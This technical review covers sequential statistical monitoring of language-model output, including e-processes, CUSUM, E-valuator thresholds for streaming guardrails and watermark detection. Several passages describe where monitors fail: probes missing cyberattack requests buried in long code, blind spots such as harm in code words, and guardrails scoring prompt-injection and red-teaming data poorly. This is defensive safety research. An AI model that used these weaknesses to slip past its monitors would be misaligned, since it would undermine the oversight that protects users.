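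Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, applied a betting test to a different stopping problem, deciding when a language model should end a long chain of reasoning and answer. Stopping early saves tokens if the model has already settled on the right answer. They asked the model for an interim answer after each chunk of reasoning and counted how many consecutive chunks had given the same one. The evidence for stopping grew when this count rose above its own slow-moving average. The test stopped the reasoning when the evidence reached $1/\alpha$, and it used no calibration data.

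Across 12 combinations of models and mathematics benchmarks, this rule was generally more accurate than a calibrated competitor for the same number of tokens. But with $\alpha$ at 10%, on average 26% of all runs stopped at a wrong answer when the full reasoning would have reached the right one, and with $\alpha$ at 1%, 13.5% did.

These results don't contradict Ville's inequality. The null hypothesis here is that the stability measure has no tendency to rise above its average after any history, not that stopping now would give a wrong answer. A model can repeat a wrong answer for several chunks before correcting itself, and the measure keeps rising while it does. Lee and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the signal and recommend adding a calibration step when an application needs a limit on wrong answers.

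They also prove a weaker bound, $\alpha c$, that allows some upward drift, where $c$ is a limit on the expected final evidence. Their estimates of $c$ for the stopping evidence ranged from 158 to 1,118. Even with $\alpha$ at 1%, the smallest estimate gives a bound of 158%, which doesn't limit how often the rule will fire.

### Watermarks have a null distribution by design

E-processes are better suited to detecting a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its text. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) mainly studies a scheme in which a secret key generates a random number between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary, at each position in the text. The watermarked model favours words with high numbers without changing the overall probability of each word.

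A detector with the key looks up the number $Y_k$ for each word in the text. A human writer chooses words without the key, so each $Y_k$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever came before. The numbers are therefore independent, even though the words in human text depend heavily on one another. Watermarked text tends to have numbers closer to 1.

The detector can turn each number into a factor that averages exactly 1 on human text. One such factor is $-\log(1-Y_k)$. If three words have the numbers 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the factors are 2.30, 3.00 and 4.61, and their product is about 31.8, which crosses a threshold of 20. The detector can also change the formula for the factor after each word, as long as it chooses the formula using only earlier numbers.

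Su and colleagues compared e-processes with detectors designed for texts of fixed length, both in simulations and on text from a small language model. The fixed-length detectors had acceptable false positive rates when used once, but the rates rose quickly when they ran after every token. Only the e-processes stayed within their false positive bound in both cases. The e-process that Su and colleagues recommend detected roughly as many watermarks as the fixed-length detectors, although one of those detectors did better in some settings.

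Guardrails have no equivalent of the secret key, so the operator has to estimate how likely a false flag is after each history.

### Harm that begins midway

The likelihood ratio in the example assumes that an unsafe response is harmful from the first check. If the harm begins later, the early passes count heavily against an alarm. For example, if a response with 16 checks passes the first ten and becomes harmful at check 11, the evidence has by then fallen to about 0.00000017. Reaching 20 would take seven consecutive flags, but only six checks remain.

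One solution is to calculate a separate likelihood ratio for each possible onset and average them. Let $L_k^{(h)}$ be the evidence at check $k$ if the harm began at check $h$. It stays at 1 until check $h$ and then multiplies the factors from that check onward. The combined evidence is

$$E_k = \sum_{h=1}^{n} w_h\,L_k^{(h)},$$

where the operator fixes the nonnegative weights $w_h$ in advance and they add up to 1. As Polson and colleagues show, a weighted average of martingales is still a martingale, so the threshold of 20 keeps its 5% bound.

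*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is an older method that forgets the early passes. It never lets past evidence count against a future alarm, because it resets any value below 1 before each check:

$$S_k = \max(1, S_{k-1}) \times \text{the factor from check } k.$$

Statisticians usually write this on a logarithmic scale, where the products become sums and the reset value is 0. The table compares these methods on the response with ten passes, using equal weights for the 16 possible onsets.

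| Results so far | Onset at check 1 | Average over onsets | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passes | 0.00000017 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Then one flag | 0.0000027 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Then two flags | 0.000044 | 21.5 | 256 |
| Then three flags | 0.00070 | 341 | 4,096 |
| Threshold for a 5% bound over 16 checks | 20 | 20 | 320 |

The average halts the response at the second flag. It can be slower when harm begins immediately, because only one-sixteenth of its weight is on the first check. Two flags at the start bring it to 17.9, so it needs a third to halt the response. If the operator instead puts half the weight on the first check and divides the rest equally, two flags at the start are enough, but harm that begins at check 11 takes three flags to detect. The operator can choose weights that reflect where harm usually begins, and a poor choice only affects how soon the monitor detects harm.

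CUSUM needs a higher threshold because, at each check, it uses the onset that gives the strongest evidence. On a safe response, the expected value of this maximum evidence value can exceed 1, so CUSUM is not an e-process. With a threshold of 20, it would halt 6.3% of safe responses with 16 independent checks and about 51% of those with 160.

CUSUM methods normally guarantee a minimum *average run length*, the average number of checks before a false alarm. *E-detectors* (2022) gives a general method for this that doesn't require the observations to be independent or identically distributed. It uses running statistics whose expected value on a safe stream grows by at most 1 per check. As *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains, a separate e-process tests for a change beginning at each possible point.

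The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for all onsets so far. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that an e-detector built from likelihood ratios gives exactly this procedure. Its running total is

$$R_k = \sum_{h=1}^{k} L_k^{(h)} = (1+R_{k-1}) \times \text{the factor from check } k.$$

On a safe stream, the factor averages 1, so the expected total rises by 1 at each check. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000, it runs for at least 1,000 checks on average before a false alarm. CUSUM uses the largest term in the same sum, so it can't reach the threshold sooner.

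An average run length doesn't limit the share of safe responses that the monitor halts. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm at the first check on 10% of safe streams and at check 1,111 on the rest. Its average run length is 1,000 checks, but if every response has 16 checks, it halts 10% of safe responses. In the example with a CUSUM threshold of 20, the average is 225 checks, yet more than 6% of safe responses with 16 checks trigger an alarm.

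If responses have at most $n$ checks, a threshold of $n/\alpha$ bounds the false alarm rate at $\alpha$. When the Shiryaev–Roberts total reaches $n/\alpha$, the equal-weight average over $n$ onsets is at least $1/\alpha$, which happens on at most a share $\alpha$ of safe responses. The CUSUM value never exceeds the total, so the same bound applies. The 320 in the table comes from this calculation. Average run length is more useful for a stream with no natural end, such as the series of interactions that Xie proposes to monitor for changes in a deployed model's behaviour.

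Real text can violate the assumptions badly. In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) monitored a small model's reasoning for repetition and drift. They scored 64-token windows, each overlapping the next by half, and accumulated the evidence with a CUSUM reset. They state that they can't prove the average factor is at most 1, so they chose the thresholds by counting alarms on runs that had gone well.

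Their thresholds suggest how far the factors were from valid evidence. On one benchmark, the threshold was 47.7 on the logarithmic scale, or about $5 \times 10^{20}$ in the units used here. A run had at most about 620 windows, so with valid factors the monitor would have raised an alarm on at most roughly one good run in $10^{18}$. It raised an alarm on 14 of 299 good runs. Ettifouri and colleagues rightly call the threshold an empirical setting, not a certificate. On the other benchmark, a threshold of 11.4 gave almost the same share of alarms, 3 in 62, so the setting doesn't transfer between tasks either.

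### Information outside the scores

An e-process is valid only for stopping rules that use the same information as the evidence. Statisticians call the information available at each step a *filtration*. The guardrail's scores form one filtration, and the full text of the prompt and response forms a more detailed one.

Choe and Ramdas demonstrate the problem with a sequence of zeros and ones. The null hypothesis, that the values were independent with a constant probability of a one, was true in every run. Their first test calculated evidence from a summary of the data, but the experiment stopped when the raw data first contained five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 runs, the evidence at that point averaged 1.39, although an e-process should average at most 1. A second test, valid for stopping rules that use the raw data, averaged 0.25.

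This doesn't break a rule that halts only when the evidence reaches 20. The scores alone determine whether the evidence ever gets that high, so outside information can't make that happen more often. The problem arises when somebody stops for another reason and then interprets the evidence. A moderator might pause a response after noticing a suspicious word, see that the evidence is 12, and treat it as the value of an e-process. That word may be what raised the guardrail's scores, so the evidence at such moments can average more than 1 even on safe responses.

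Choe and Ramdas fix this with an *adjuster*, a function that reduces the highest evidence so far to a value that is valid at any stopping point. One adjuster takes the square root and subtracts 1, so the moderator could claim evidence of 20 only if the original evidence had reached 441. Other adjusters reduce the evidence less, and Choe and Ramdas describe the reduction needed to restore validity as logarithmic.

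Outside information can also invalidate the halting rule if it affects the checks or the stakes. Suppose an operator saves computing time by running the guardrail only when a keyword filter fires. The guardrail might falsely flag 5% of all safe prefixes but 40% of those containing the keywords. If the monitor still uses factors of 16 and 0.21, each check multiplies the evidence on a safe response by an average of 6.5, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. The operator would need to base the factors on the false positive rate for the prefixes that the filter selects. Sokolova and Sokolov advise trial designers to record what information was available at each analysis and which decisions could depend on it, and a guardrail operator could do the same for the schedule of checks.

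A similar difficulty can arise when two guardrails use different information. If one scores the text and the other scores the model's internal activations, each may produce a valid e-process for its own scores, but their average may not be valid for a monitor that sees both. The average can reach 20 only if at least one of the two does, and each has at most a 5% chance of doing so in error. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 10%, instead of the 5% that a valid average would guarantee.

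## Which method works better when the score distributions are unknown?

An operator who doesn't know how the scores of safe and unsafe responses are distributed can calibrate a threshold either on the raw scores or on a likelihood ratio estimated from labelled responses. Sadhuka and colleagues found that the likelihood ratio caught far more failures, but Schirmer and colleagues found that the raw scores did about as well and raised alarms earlier.

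### Estimating the likelihood ratio

E-valuator, a method from Sadhuka and colleagues, randomly splits the labelled calibration set in half. The operator uses the first half to train a separate classifier for each check. Classifier $k$ takes the first $k$ scores of a response and estimates the probability $g_k$ that the response is unsafe.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response is unsafe, given its scores, equal the odds before any scores times the likelihood ratio. Dividing by the earlier odds therefore leaves an estimate of the ratio:

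$$\hat L_k = \frac{g_k}{1-g_k}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of unsafe responses in the first half. If 20% of responses are unsafe and the third classifier returns 50%, the estimated ratio after three checks is $1 \times 0.8/0.2 = 4$.

Each classifier takes all the scores so far as input, so it can learn that a second flag adds little information after a first. The operator no longer has to specify how the checks depend on each other. Sadhuka and colleagues used logistic regression, which can capture only some kinds of dependence. But a more flexible classifier gave nearly the same results on the one dataset where they tried it.

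Response length also counts as evidence in the ratio, because classifier $k$ is trained only on responses that reach check $k$, while $\pi$ comes from all responses. Suppose 10% of all responses are unsafe, but 50% of those that reach check 8 are unsafe. Even if the scores are uninformative, classifier 8 returns 50% and the estimated ratio is 9. This helps detection if unsafe responses tend to be longer, but it also concentrates false alarms on long safe responses.

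### Why the estimate needs a calibrated threshold

If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would justify a threshold of $1/\alpha$, and the operator wouldn't need the second half of the data. But an estimated ratio can average more than 1 on safe responses, and then the inequality doesn't apply.

In the earlier example with independent checks, the guardrail falsely flagged 5% of safe prefixes, each flag multiplied the evidence by 16, and a threshold of 20 halted about 0.9% of safe responses. Suppose the operator has to estimate this false-flag rate from 40 safe responses, and the guardrail flags one of them. The estimate is 2.5%, so each flag now multiplies the evidence by $0.80/0.025 = 32$, and one flag at the first check is enough to halt. Over 16 checks, the monitor halts about 5.8% of safe responses, exceeding the 5% limit that a threshold of 20 should guarantee.

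About 40% of samples of this size would give an estimate of 2.5% or lower. In 13% of samples, the guardrail flags none of the 40 responses. The estimated ratio for a flag is then infinite, so any single flag halts the response, and the false alarm rate over 16 checks is 56%.

E-valuator therefore uses the second half of the data to set the threshold. The operator replays the safe responses in that half, records the highest value that $\hat L_k$ reaches in each, and uses those maxima to choose a threshold for which the error bound holds with high probability. The bound holds even if $\hat L_k$ is a poor estimate, because the trained classifiers are a fixed scoring function at this stage. Reusing the first half would invalidate the bound, since the classifiers may overfit those responses and make their maxima too low.

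Splitting the data between training and calibration makes the threshold more cautious. With 199 safe responses, a 5% target and 95% confidence, a threshold on the raw scores can allow four false alarms in calibration. If E-valuator uses 99 of those responses for training, a threshold calibrated on the other 100 can allow only one.

*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also replaces $1/\alpha$ with a threshold calibrated on maxima, but it starts from valid e-processes and aims for more detections. It chooses the threshold by the same ranking rule as conformal risk control. The threshold can be well below $1/\alpha$, but it applies only to the monitoring length used to calibrate it.

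### Randomizing the last check

The randomized method in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) recovers some of the lost detections without calibration. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a version they call *randomized Ville*, in which the monitor uses the threshold $1/\alpha$ at every check except the last. At the last check, it draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the evidence is at least $U/\alpha$. With a 5% target and final evidence of 12, the probability of an alarm at that check is $12/20 = 60\%$.

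The bound follows from the definition of an e-process. If the evidence at the stopping point is $E$, the probability of an alarm is at most $\alpha E$. The average of $E$ over safe responses is at most 1, so the average probability of an alarm is at most $\alpha$.

The gain can be large when the evidence often ends just below the threshold. In the earlier example where all checks agree, the correct evidence is either 16 or 0.21, so a monitor with a threshold of 20 never halts a response. With the random draw, the monitor raises an alarm on 80% of the responses that end at 16 and on about 1% of the rest. This gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5% and a detection rate of 64%, compared with a detection rate of 80% at the same false alarm rate for a rule that halts at the first flag.

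These extra alarms come too late to help a streaming guardrail much. By the last check, the model has written the whole response, and the operator can withhold only what is still in the buffer. Two responses with identical scores may also get different decisions. The bound again requires a valid e-process, and an estimated ratio may not be one.

### E-valuator's results on AI agents

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of general or medical questions. Two of the three agents used tools, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. Claude Haiku 3.5 was the verifier that scored each step for the tool-using agents. The verifier for Claude Sonnet 4 was a *process reward model*, a model trained to judge the individual steps of a solution.

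These verifiers were weak, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70. AUC is the probability that a successful run scores higher than an unsuccessful one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each of 50 random splits used 20% of the data for calibration and 80% for testing. The table shows the average results on HotpotQA with a target false alarm rate of 40%.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
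|---|---|---|
| Raw score, halt below 0.40 | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, randomized Ville | 84% | 41% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 78% | 31% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

On HotpotQA, E-valuator detected more than twice as many failures as the calibrated threshold on the raw score, but it also stopped more than twice as many successful runs. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same false alarm rate. A monitor that chose at random between the two raw-score thresholds for each run could match E-valuator's 31% false alarm rate and would detect about 55% of failures. At that rate, E-valuator's advantage is about 23 percentage points instead of 42.

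The calibrated raw-score threshold used less than a third of its 40% allowance. Tied scores are a more likely cause than the safety margin, since E-valuator used the same margin and reached 31%. Claude Haiku gave its probabilities as text, and if it often gave the same round numbers, many successful runs would have shared a lowest score. The estimated ratio combines several scores, so it has more distinct values and allows a finer choice of threshold. Some of E-valuator's gain may therefore come from breaking ties.

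Randomized Ville and E-valuator used the same estimated ratio, so they differ only in how they decide when to halt. Randomized Ville exceeded its 40% target by one percentage point on HotpotQA and also broke its bound on MATH, AIME and MMLU-Pro. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute these violations to errors in the estimated ratio. E-valuator stayed within its targets on all six datasets and had the highest or joint-highest detection rate among the monitors that did so.

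E-valuator also tended to stop failing runs sooner. On MATH, a set of competition problems, with a 30% target, it took 5.5 steps on average, while the other monitors took at least 6.8. On HotpotQA with a 40% target, it took 3.2 steps, compared with 4.3 for the calibrated raw-score threshold. AIME, another set of competition problems, was the only dataset where E-valuator was slower than that threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues don't state how they counted runs that a monitor never stopped. If they counted the full length of those runs, E-valuator's averages would be lower partly because it caught more failures.

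### A single threshold on the raw scores

Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors on the same scores and calibration data. Two put a single threshold on the raw score, one set by conformal risk control and the other by the high-probability method. The other two used E-valuator's estimated ratio, one with the calibrated threshold and one with $1/\alpha$.

On MATH, the monitored models were Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A newer process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored each step. The high-probability raw-score threshold detected about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator with its calibrated threshold. Conformal risk control detected more than the high-probability threshold, as expected, because its bound holds only on average. Both of these raw-score methods raised alarms about halfway through the solution, much earlier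 than either version of E-valuator.

The version with threshold $1/\alpha$ had the highest detection rate at small targets, but on Mistral-7B it exceeded its false alarm bound at targets of 5% and 10%. Only about a quarter of Mistral's solutions were correct, so there were few successful examples for learning the ratio. These targets also set the threshold at 20 and 10, and few correct solutions in a small calibration set have evidence that high. Sadhuka and colleagues found the same kind of failure with randomized Ville.

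Two further tests used harmful text. One used FineHarm, where a Streaming Content Monitor scored each response token by token and the detection rate was close to 100%. The task was unusually easy because the monitor had been trained on FineHarm's training data and the dataset's benign responses are filtered. The raw-score thresholds detected more of the unsafe responses than the other methods did.

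The other test used Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people try to get a language model to say something harmful over several turns. Llama Guard, a general-purpose guardrail, scored the conversation after each turn. Detection stayed below 80% for every monitor, and E-valuator with its calibrated threshold did best. All the monitors stayed within their false alarm bounds on both datasets, and the raw-score thresholds again raised alarms earlier. But Llama Guard scored only complete turns, so this test doesn't measure how well the monitors handle an unfinished response.

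Schirmer and colleagues also tried a score that takes much less compute and comes from the monitored model itself. They used the lowest log-probability the model assigned to any token in each step as a sign of uncertainty. On Mistral's solutions, with false alarm rates near 30%, the monitors detected about 50% of the wrong answers with this score and more than 90% with the process reward model. The gap appeared for all four monitors. In that test, the quality of the score mattered far more than the choice between a raw-score threshold and a likelihood ratio.

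A separate experiment calibrated the raw-score thresholds to limit missed detections instead. The monitors met their targets on both models but had a higher false alarm rate on Claude than on Mistral. Claude makes fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer wrong solutions for calibration and forces a larger margin. Its mistakes may also be harder for the verifier to spot.

### Why the verdicts differ

The largest difference between the two studies is probably the verifier. On MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues used an older process reward model with an AUC of 0.69, while Schirmer and colleagues used one that caught more than 90% of Mistral's errors at a 30% false alarm rate. Combining a score with earlier ones helps more when the verifier is weak, because a single bad score from a strong verifier already identifies most failures. The red-teaming result fits this explanation, since E-valuator did best there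 and Llama Guard was the weaker of the two guardrails.

The number of checks also matters. An agent that answers a question in five steps needs five classifiers, and the last has only five inputs. A response with 160 token checks needs 160 classifiers, and the last has 160 inputs but can learn only from responses that long. A threshold on the raw scores needs no such classifiers, which Schirmer and colleagues count among its advantages.

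The likelihood ratio may also be slow to raise an alarm because it uses the same threshold at every check. Suppose the estimated ratio never exceeds 5 at the first check, because one score is weak evidence, but can exceed 500 by the tenth. If safe responses sometimes reach 30 at later checks, the threshold has to be about 30, so no response can trigger an alarm at the first check. Raw scores have the same range at every check, so a very bad first score can halt a response immediately.

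Ding and colleagues also let the threshold vary with position, but they use multipliers instead of the offsets used for raw scores. The monitor halts when the evidence exceeds $c\,g_k$, where the operator fixes the positive numbers $g_k$ in advance and calibrates $c$. Lower values of $g_k$ at the start make early alarms easier, but a value that is too low at one check raises the threshold at every other check. Suppose $g_1$ is 0.01 and the other values are 1. If a safe response's evidence stays at 1, the highest ratio of its evidence to $g_k$ is 100. If most safe responses are like this, $c$ is at least 100, so the evidence must exceed 100 at every later check.

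### When fewer detections make a monitor look faster

Schirmer and colleagues leave missed responses out of their average delay, so a monitor can score well on it by missing the difficult ones. Suppose two monitors each check ten unsafe responses, five blatant and five subtle, and each response is ten sentences long.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Five blatant responses | halts at check 2 | halts at check 2 |
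| Five subtle responses | never halts | halts at check 8 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 100% |
| Average delay, detected responses only | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average delay, counting each miss as 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Monitor B is at least as good as monitor A on every response, but its average delay is more than twice as long. Counting each miss as a delay of 1 corrects the ranking, because the model writes the whole response when a monitor misses an unsafe response. The corrected figure is the average share of an unsafe response that the model writes.

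This effect could explain part of the gap that Schirmer and colleagues found, since they note that the E-valuator monitors detected more wrong solutions on MATH, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Suppose a raw-score threshold catches 85% of failures with an average delay of 0.50, and another monitor catches the same failures at the same points plus another 5% at the end. The second monitor's average delay is only 0.53. A large gap in delay between monitors with similar detection rates therefore has to come mostly from later alarms on the same responses or from catching different responses. Reporting the delay on responses that both monitors caught would separate these two causes.

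### What does anytime validity add?

The operator usually fixes a guardrail's stopping rule in advance, and the responses it scores have a maximum length. In that setting, a threshold calibrated on each response's highest score already covers every check. Anytime validity would help if the operator later allowed longer responses or if a moderator sometimes stopped a response for another reason. But E-valuator can't guarantee anytime validity, because a ratio estimated from data doesn't reliably have it.

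Anytime validity can also lower the detection rate, as it did in the simulated clinical trial. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 observations in which a conventional test, run once at the end, detects an effect 91% of the time. A sequential likelihood ratio test with the threshold $1/\alpha$ detects it 79% of the time, or 84% with a random draw at the end. Both sequential figures assume that the effect size is known in advance. If it has to be learned as the data arrive, detection falls to 47%. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 90% for a conventional test to 44% for an e-process.

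Both works argue that the loss is avoidable. Koning and van Meer start with any valid test of the complete data. After each observation, they calculate the probability that this test will eventually reject, assuming the null hypothesis is true. This probability is anytime-valid, and after the last observation it matches the original test's decision.

A guardrail could use *stochastic curtailment*, an older form of the idea, which Koning and van Meer trace to a 1982 paper by Lan and colleagues. Suppose a check of the complete response has a false alarm rate of $\alpha$. The monitor calculates the probability that this final check will flag the response, assuming the response is safe, and halts early once that probability exceeds some level $\gamma$. The overall false alarm rate is then at most $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha = 4.5\%$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 5%.

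Such a rule may rarely raise early alarms, because the monitor waits until the final flag is nearly certain. In Koning and van Meer's illustration with 100 observations, the probability stayed above 99.9% only after the 77th. The calculation also requires the operator to know how the scores of safe responses develop. If the operator must estimate this from data, the running probability needs a calibrated threshold, as E-valuator's ratio does.

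### The tested targets are loose

A service with a million safe responses a day would wrongly halt up to 400,000 of them at a false-alarm target of 40%, up to 50,000 at 5% and up to 1,000 at 0.1%. Sadhuka and colleagues discuss their results for targets of 30% to 50% in the most detail, and the log-probability experiment by Schirmer and colleagues covers targets of 5% to 50%.

A high target for the false alarm rate can make sense when the goal is to save computation. In one setting on MATH, E-valuator reduced the number of tokens by 16%, while the agent's accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Some users might accept that loss of accuracy if they can run a failed problem again. But a chat service that interrupted harmless answers at a similar rate would be hard to use.

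The ranking of the methods could change at lower targets, because the threshold then depends on the few safe responses with the most extreme values, where the estimated ratio is based on the least data. E-valuator also needs much more data at lower targets. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues used, the half of the data that sets the threshold must contain at least 8 safe responses for a 40% target, 116 for 5%, 765 for 1% and 10,230 for 0.1%. The figure for 0.1% is more than three times the minimum for a high-probability threshold on the raw scores at 95% confidence. The operator also needs further labelled responses, both safe and unsafe, to train the classifiers.

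## How does an inaccurate guardrail change the decision to stop?

Noisy guardrail scores mainly delay the monitor's alarm. A wrong figure for the guardrail's accuracy can invalidate the bound on false alarms. If the guardrail never recognises some kind of harm, checking its scores more often won't catch that harm.

### Weak scores slow the evidence

Suppose a guardrail flags a share $d$ of unsafe prefixes and a share $f$ of safe ones, independently at each check. A flag multiplies the evidence by $d/f$ and a pass multiplies it by $(1-d)/(1-f)$. On an unsafe response, the logarithm of the evidence therefore grows at each check by an average of

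$$\mu = d\log\frac{d}{f} + (1-d)\log\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The guardrail in the earlier examples, with $d$ at 80% and $f$ at 5%, has a $\mu$ of 1.91. A guardrail that flags 60% of unsafe prefixes and 20% of safe ones has a $\mu$ of 0.38. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so reaching that threshold takes roughly 2 checks with the first guardrail and 8 with the second.

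| | Flags 80% of unsafe, 5% of safe | Flags 60% of unsafe, 20% of safe |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for a flag, for a pass | 16, 0.21 | 3, 0.5 |
| Estimated checks to reach 20 ($\log 20/\mu$) | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| Exact average | 2.65 | 8.9 |
| Detection rate within 5 checks | 96% | 37% |
| Detection rate within 16 checks | over 99.9% | 90% |
| False alarm rate over 16 checks | 0.9% | 3.2% |

Both guardrails stay within the 5% bound on false alarms because the operator used the correct factors for each, but the weaker one is useful only on long responses. A different stopping rule can't shorten its delay much, since *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves that the number of observations needed has lower bounds that grow in proportion to $1/\mu$ or slightly faster. More frequent checks help only if each adds new information.

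### A wrong accuracy figure breaks the bound

Now suppose the guardrail falsely flags 10% of safe prefixes, whatever happened at earlier checks, but the operator still assumes 5%. The monitor keeps using the factors 16 and 0.21. On a safe response, the average factor is

$$m = 0.10 \times 16 + 0.90 \times 0.21 \approx 1.79,$$

so the expected evidence after $n$ checks is $1.79^n$, when it should be 1.

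Ville's inequality still gives a bound, though a weaker one. Dividing the evidence $L_k$ by $m^k$ produces a process that does average 1 on safe responses. If $L_k$ reaches $1/\alpha$ at any of the first $n$ checks, the divided process reaches at least $1/(\alpha m^n)$. Therefore

$$P\left(L_k \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } k \le n\right) \le \alpha\, m^n.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, this bound is 8.9% for one check, 29% for three and 92% for five. From the sixth check on, it exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee. *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) shows that for a single step, evidence that averages up to $1+\eta$ raises the error bound from $\alpha$ to $(1+\eta)\alpha$. In a monitor, the bound grows by this factor with every check.

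A monitor that loses the bound can still meet its target. In this example, it halts 3.9% of safe responses over 16 independent checks, up from 0.9% but still under 5%. The expected evidence grows because a few safe responses get many flags, but on a typical safe response the evidence still falls. The operator can't rely on this. In the earlier example where the operator estimated a 5% rate as 2.5%, the average factor is almost the same, 1.80, yet the monitor exceeds its target. In a simulation by Polson and colleagues with up to 500 observations and a 5% target, the exact likelihood ratio gave 4.2% false rejections, while an "ML-based" ratio that wasn't a valid e-process gave 22.5%.

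An operator who doubts the accuracy figure can build in a margin. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) constructs a sequential test that stays valid as long as each observation's distribution, given the past, is within a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the assumed one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a guardrail that returns only a flag or a pass, a margin of five percentage points around a 5% false positive rate means calculating the evidence as if the rate were 10%. A flag then multiplies the evidence by 8 instead of 16. If the true rate is 5% after all, the margin reduces $\mu$ modestly, from 1.91 to 1.36.

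Choosing $\varepsilon$ is harder. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies a related test that limits the influence of extreme observations, and proves that even slightly underestimating $\varepsilon$ can, in the worst case, push one of the test's two error rates towards 100%. A threshold calibrated on whole responses avoids this problem because it doesn't assume an accuracy.

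### Errors that more checks can't remove

A guardrail can also flag 80% of unsafe prefixes on average by flagging most prefixes in most unsafe responses and none in the rest. Suppose it never flags one kind of harm, such as instructions written in code words, which makes up 10% of unsafe responses. On the other 90%, it flags eight prefixes in nine. A monitor that halts at the first flag then detects 80% of unsafe responses with one check, 89% with two, and never more than 90% however many checks it runs. If every unsafe prefix had the same 80% chance of a flag, five independent checks would detect 99.97%.

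A blind spot also limits rules that use raw scores. If the guardrail scores a share $s$ of unsafe responses exactly as it scores safe ones, no rule can halt them more often than it halts safe ones. With a false alarm rate of $F$, the detection rate is therefore at most $1 - s + sF$. If $s$ is 10% and $F$ is 5%, the limit is 90.5%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger blind spot in *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. A probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of requests for help with cyberattacks in short prompts, but 99% of those placed among whole code repositories, probably because the average diluted a short request. The probe scored prompts, not responses, but a guardrail that averages over a long prefix could fail in the same way at every check.

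Changing the probe's design reduced the problem. A probe that took the highest average over any ten-token window missed only 3% of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts. Another variant missed none of them but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, so eliminating missed attacks can cause many false alarms.

The trade-off between false alarms and misses has a hard limit, which depends on how much the score sequences of safe and unsafe responses overlap. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of a score sequence $s$ on a safe response and $q(s)$ its probability on an unsafe one. Any stopping rule that uses only the scores halts on some sequences and not on others. Each sequence that it halts on adds $p(s)$ to the false alarm rate, and each one that it lets through adds $q(s)$ to the missed detection rate. The two rates therefore satisfy

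$$\text{false alarm rate} + \text{missed detection rate} \;\ge\; \sum_s \min\{p(s), q(s)\}.$$

For one check by the guardrail with rates of 80% and 5%, the overlap on the right is $0.05 + 0.20 = 25\%$, so no rule can meet both targets of 5% false alarms and 10% misses. With independent checks, the overlap falls to 13.8% after two checks and 4.1% after four. After four, a rule that needs two flags in total gives 1.4% false alarms and 2.7% misses. If the checks always agree, the overlap stays at 25% even after 160 checks.

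A low overlap doesn't guarantee that a rule can meet both targets. After two independent checks, the overlap is below 15%, the sum of the two targets, but the best rule with 5% false alarms still misses 20% of unsafe responses. An operator can test whether a plain threshold can meet both targets by calibrating it once for each. If the false alarm target requires a threshold of at least 0.82 and the missed detection target requires at most 0.74, no single threshold meets both.

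*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open guardrails on 13 datasets and found average false positive rates of 6% to 10% and miss rates of 46% to 59%. It treated each guardrail as a service that returns only a single yes-or-no verdict. The overlap then equals the sum of the two error rates, which was 53% for the best of the three. Several of the datasets consist of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in other text to take over a model, and guardrails made mainly for harmful content may handle these poorly. Even so, no stopping rule applied to one such verdict could have met ordinary targets on this mix of datasets.

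### Halt now or wait?

An operator also has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other. Let $c_F$ be the cost of halting a safe response and $c_R$ the cost of releasing an unsafe one. If the response is unsafe with probability $p$, given everything the guardrail has seen, halting costs $(1-p)c_F$ on average and releasing the rest costs $p\,c_R$. Halting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_R}.$$

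*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) uses the same formula to decide when a doctor should treat a patient. If releasing an unsafe response is 20 times as bad as halting a safe one, the operator should halt whenever the probability that the response is unsafe is above $1/21$, or 4.8%.

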